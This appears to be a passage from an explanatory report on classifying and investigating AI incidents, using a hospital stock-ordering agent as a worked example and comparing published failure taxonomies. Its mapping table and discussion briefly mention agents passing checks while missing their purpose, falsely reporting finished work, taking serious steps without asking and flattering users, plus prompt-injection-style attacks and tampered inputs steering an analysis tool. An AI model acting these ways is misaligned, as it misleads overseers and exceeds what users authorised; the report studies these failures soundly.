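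STPA also doesn't indicate which problems are likely. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case method, so the hospitals would still have to judge whether the missing kits deserve more attention than the surplus masks. The analysis covers only the loops that analysts draw, so if they don't know that wards keep spares in cupboards, they will leave the cupboards out. Learned controllers need extra work because their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an analyst can read. Barrett and colleagues analyse only a simple loop, and leave systems with several agents, or with no single controller, to later work.

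A language model can help fill in the tables, but the analysis tool then becomes another component that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser* applies STPA to such tools. The hazards it identifies include a report that is emailed while validation errors remain unresolved, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. An organisation can use FMEA for its scanners and other equipment, and reserve STPA for the few components with real authority.

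### Six questions about an incident

Some failures will still get through. After one of them, investigators can work through the following questions in order:

| Question | Records that help to answer it | What the answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What did the work require? | The law, contract or clinical guideline, and people who know the job | The standard for judging everything else |
| Did the component meet its specification? | The specification and software version in force, and the inputs received | A malfunction, or a specification failure if the specification left out part of the requirement |
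| Was the situation it assumed real? | Readings from other sources, and accounts from people who were there | Context blindness |
| What did it optimise? | Its objective, its training data and any targets | A wrong signal |
| What multiplied the harm? | The number and timing of its actions, and who else uses it | Speed-scale amplification |
| Why did nobody stop it? | The alerts it sent, who received them, and what those people could do | A lack of time, information or authority |

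The question about the requirement comes first because investigators who begin with the specification tend to accept it as the standard. The question about stopping comes last because the person nearest the harm is the easiest to blame, and an investigator who starts there may look no further. All six questions are worth answering even when an early answer seems to explain the whole incident.

Suppose the hospitals had started their agent without the constraints. On a Thursday, staff at one hospital treat the victims of a bus crash and take the hospital's last six chest drain kits without scanning them. On Sunday, another patient needs a kit and waits 50 minutes while a taxi brings one from outside the group.

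The requirement was that a kit should be on the shelf when a patient needs one. The agent met its specification, since a perfect version with the same record would also have found six kits and ordered none. But the specification wrongly assumed that another hospital could lend a kit. To minimise the money tied up in stock, the agent had reduced this hospital's kits from twelve to six. It had done much the same at the other eleven hospitals, so none had a kit to lend. The storekeeper could have stepped in, but received a nightly list of 900 items that did not highlight the kits.

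This one incident therefore has four labels. If staff had scanned the kits and deliveries took two days, new ones would have arrived on Saturday. Six kits would have remained after the crash if the agent had kept twelve in stock, and two if somebody had specified a minimum of eight. Any one of these changes would have prevented the wait, so calling one failure "the cause" is mostly a decision about what to repair. The hospitals should record all the labels and expect the percentages in their annual summary to add up to more than 100.

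Some researchers allow only one label per incident. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children this way, recording the failure closest to the harm when several contributed. They found that harm was most often associated with misuse, poor governance and unsuitable deployment, and less often with defects in the model. That may be true, but their rule biases the result in that direction, because a user's action or a missing procedure is usually closer to the harm than a decision about training data.

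### Comparing existing classifications

A classification can sort incidents by why they happened or by what harm they did. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) review both kinds and argue that having several can be useful for answering different questions. The public AI Incident Database hosts several of them on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, though none covers the whole database.

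Inconsistent definitions of "incident" cause more trouble because legal duties depend on them. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm, while California's SB 53 also covers certain deceptive behaviour by a model that has only raised the risk of catastrophe. An organisation could therefore have to report a near miss in California but not in the EU.

Five classifications of causes are worth comparing with the four failure modes. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which AI products didn't work, and argues that debates about AI ethics too often assume that AI products work. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" for designers who leave out the social setting of a system.

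The other three concern agents. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) lists seven failures seen in systems that run continuously. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses 163,487 Reddit posts to sort the ways agents depart from users' expectations into 23 categories.

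A rough mapping looks like this:

| Classification | Wrong signal | Context blindness | Specification failure | Speed and scale | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Tasks for which no good data exist, such as predicting where crime occurs | Changed conditions, unforeseen uses | Poor design choices, missing safety features | No category | Attacks, false claims by sellers, tasks that make no sense |
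| Selbst and colleagues | Reducing an idea like fairness to a formula | Moving a tool to a new setting, or overlooking how the tool changes that setting | Drawing the system's boundary too narrowly | No category | Using technology where none is needed |
| Ezell and colleagues | Misspecified rewards, misleading feedback | Missing or false information | Unclear tasks or instructions | No category | Attacks through text that the agent reads |
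| Pandey | Drift towards a proxy, repetitive output | Out-of-date data, a mistaken identity | Cruder decisions when the system is busy | Errors that spread from step to step | Right decisions with wrong explanations |
| Mittal and colleagues | Passing a check while missing its purpose | Keeping to a plan that events have overtaken | Taking serious steps without asking | Running on without progress, in part | False reports of work done, wasted money |

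Several of these schemes also include malfunctions. Raji and colleagues call them implementation failures, and an agent that ignores an explicit instruction would usually count as one.

The last column contains three kinds of problem that fit poorly into the four modes. Attackers can deliberately cause any of the failures, and an organisation needs different defences against attacks. An agent that falsely reports having finished a job makes its failure harder to notice, whatever the cause. Some components should not exist, such as Raji and colleagues' example of software that supposedly detects criminality from a person's face. Classifying this as a wrong signal would incorrectly imply that a better signal might fix it.

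Speed and scale hardly appear in these schemes, perhaps because the schemes classify errors by cause rather than by how far they spread. Pan and colleagues do include a level for networks and governance, where one agent's mistake spreads to others.

Different schemes can classify the same incident differently. Raji and colleagues list the first version of Epic's sepsis model as an implementation failure, because its makers may have tested it too little. Under the four modes it is mainly a wrong signal, since Epic trained it on billing records that left out sepsis cases that clinicians had missed. Both descriptions are accurate, but better training labels might have fixed the problem, which better testing would only have revealed.

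One of Pandey's cases also fits several modes. A program matched a client to a near-duplicate record, and each later step fetched and analysed the wrong person's data. Every step passed its own checks, and the growing file made the mistake look more convincing. The team took several days to notice. The failure counts as context blindness, because every later step assumed the client was right, and arguably as a specification failure, because nobody required the later steps to account for the uncertainty of the match. Pandey's seven modes come from one engineer's observations and don't show how common each failure is.

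### Whether people agree on the labels

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two people would get by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people agree on the label for 75 per cent of incidents and would agree on 25 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67. Jiao and colleagues used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. By the usual convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative ones.

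*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified breakdowns in the computer services that run AI models by four causes, such as infrastructure or configuration. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) used six classes for incidents in which an AI system had gone wrong in use. Their results look much better than those from the broader schemes:

| Study | What people labelled | Cases compared | Agreement beyond chance |
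|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Six classes of failure | 20 | 1.00 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Four causes of service breakdowns | 31 | 0.89 |
| Mittal and colleagues | 23 ways in which agents let users down | 95 | 0.71 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure modes in incidents involving children | 150 | 0.67 |

The perfect score comes from the author and one other person. With only 20 cases, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent. They also judged four of the 20 ambiguous. In one, a model invented legal citations, and both people happened to label the case by its consequence, legal liability, rather than its cause, the model's error.

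Agreement seems higher when the labels name a piece of equipment than when they require a judgement about how people ought to behave. Jiao and colleagues had the most trouble separating improper use from malicious use, and breaches of local norms from breaches of the rules. They treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

Even invented cases, in which the writer controls every detail, can be ambiguous. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios, each meant to illustrate one of twelve failure modes, and asked eight experts to identify the modes. Based on the answers, they recategorised two scenarios and accepted additional plausible modes for four others.

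None of these studies tested the four modes used here. An organisation that adopts them should have two people label about 30 of its past incidents separately and then discuss their disagreements, which often show that the two have different requirements in mind.

### A study of AI incidents at work

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to measure how often a mismatch between workers' needs and a system's design leads to harm. They started with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database and worked in four steps:

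1. A language model picked out 286 incidents that had happened at work. Separately, 202 workers and 197 developers rated how an AI system should behave in 171 tasks, using twelve pairs of traits such as "imaginative" and "practical".
2. The language model matched the tasks to the incidents. This left 214 incidents, in which tasks from the list occurred 482 times.
3. For each occurrence, the model judged whether the AI had shown the opposite of a trait that workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened otherwise. It found such a mismatch in 378 occurrences across 179 incidents, or 83.6 per cent of the 214.
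4. The researchers attributed a mismatch to developers if the surveyed developers preferred the trait that had caused the trouble.

They report that developers may be responsible for 74 per cent of the mismatched tasks, though their own counts, 293 out of 378, give 77.5 per cent. A larger problem is that the surveyed developers had not built the systems in the incidents, so their preferences are only a guess at what the real designers intended. The figure also covers only tasks in which the language model had already found a mismatch, not all workplace incidents.

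The 83.6 per cent figure has a different weakness. The most common mismatch, found in 58.8 per cent of the mismatched tasks, was that workers wanted a precise system and got a basic one. Almost any mistake can count as a lack of precision, and almost any incident would have gone better without it. When a legal tool made up court cases, the study described the tool as too imaginative, which restates the error but doesn't explain it.

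The researchers compared the language model's labels with their own and found kappas of 0.85 to 0.97. For the first two steps, however, they revised their instructions after seeing the model's mistakes on 100 incidents, then measured agreement on the same 100. The model would probably agree with them less often on new incidents.

In the study, workers in human resources wanted systems that could explain their decisions, while the developers valued speed more highly. Amazon's system for managing delivery drivers shows how such a difference can do harm. It based dismissals mainly on punctuality and penalised drivers for delays caused by traffic or difficult routes. Punctuality was the wrong measure of good work, and the specification included no way to consider the reasons for a delay. Before designing a system, developers could find such differences cheaply by surveying the people who do the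 task.

### Hindsight and missing records

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, participants who were told the outcome of an episode rated that outcome as more likely than those who weren't told, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

Hindsight can affect how investigators classify an incident as well as whom they blame. Once they know that staff skip the scanner in emergencies, they can easily conclude that the specification should have required a hand count. Almost any false assumption can be reclassified as an omission this way. To limit this, investigators can write down what the designers knew at the time. They can also give a reviewer the stock records from before the crash, for the kits and for 50 items that never ran out, and ask which items need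 attention. If the reviewer doesn't pick the kits, telling storekeepers to be more careful is unlikely to help.

Missing records are harder to correct for. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases usually lack an agent's instructions and reasoning, because companies report voluntarily and this information can be sensitive. Without the specification or the inputs, investigators can't determine whether the component malfunctioned. Jiao and colleagues could not assign a category of harm to an individual child in 112 of their incidents.

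An incomplete incident record can also lead to the wrong fix. For the false gun alert at the Baltimore County school, Jiao and colleagues list as a contributing failure that no person had to confirm the alert before armed police responded. But three people had already reviewed the alert and cancelled it. Two careful people relying on the database entry would both recommend adding a review, even though the problem was that the principal had not noticed the cancellation.

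Investigators should therefore be able to answer "unknown" to any of the six questions. One scheme that Sidhu and colleagues describe marks every label as known or potential. An organisation investigating its own incidents can do better than the public databases if it saves each version of the specification, the inputs, the permissions and the approvals before anything goes wrong.

Many failures are never recorded. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and their answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. When shown written examples, at least one participant had experienced each category. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Participants also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice. An organisation that only invites staff to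 report problems will probably miss some of these failures, so it should show staff examples and ask about each one.

Incident counts also don't show how risky a component is unless someone records how much it was used. If one agent has 30 recorded incidents in three million tasks and another has 10 in 100,000, the second has fewer incidents but ten times the incident rate. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use incident reports to identify causes, but not to calculate rates.
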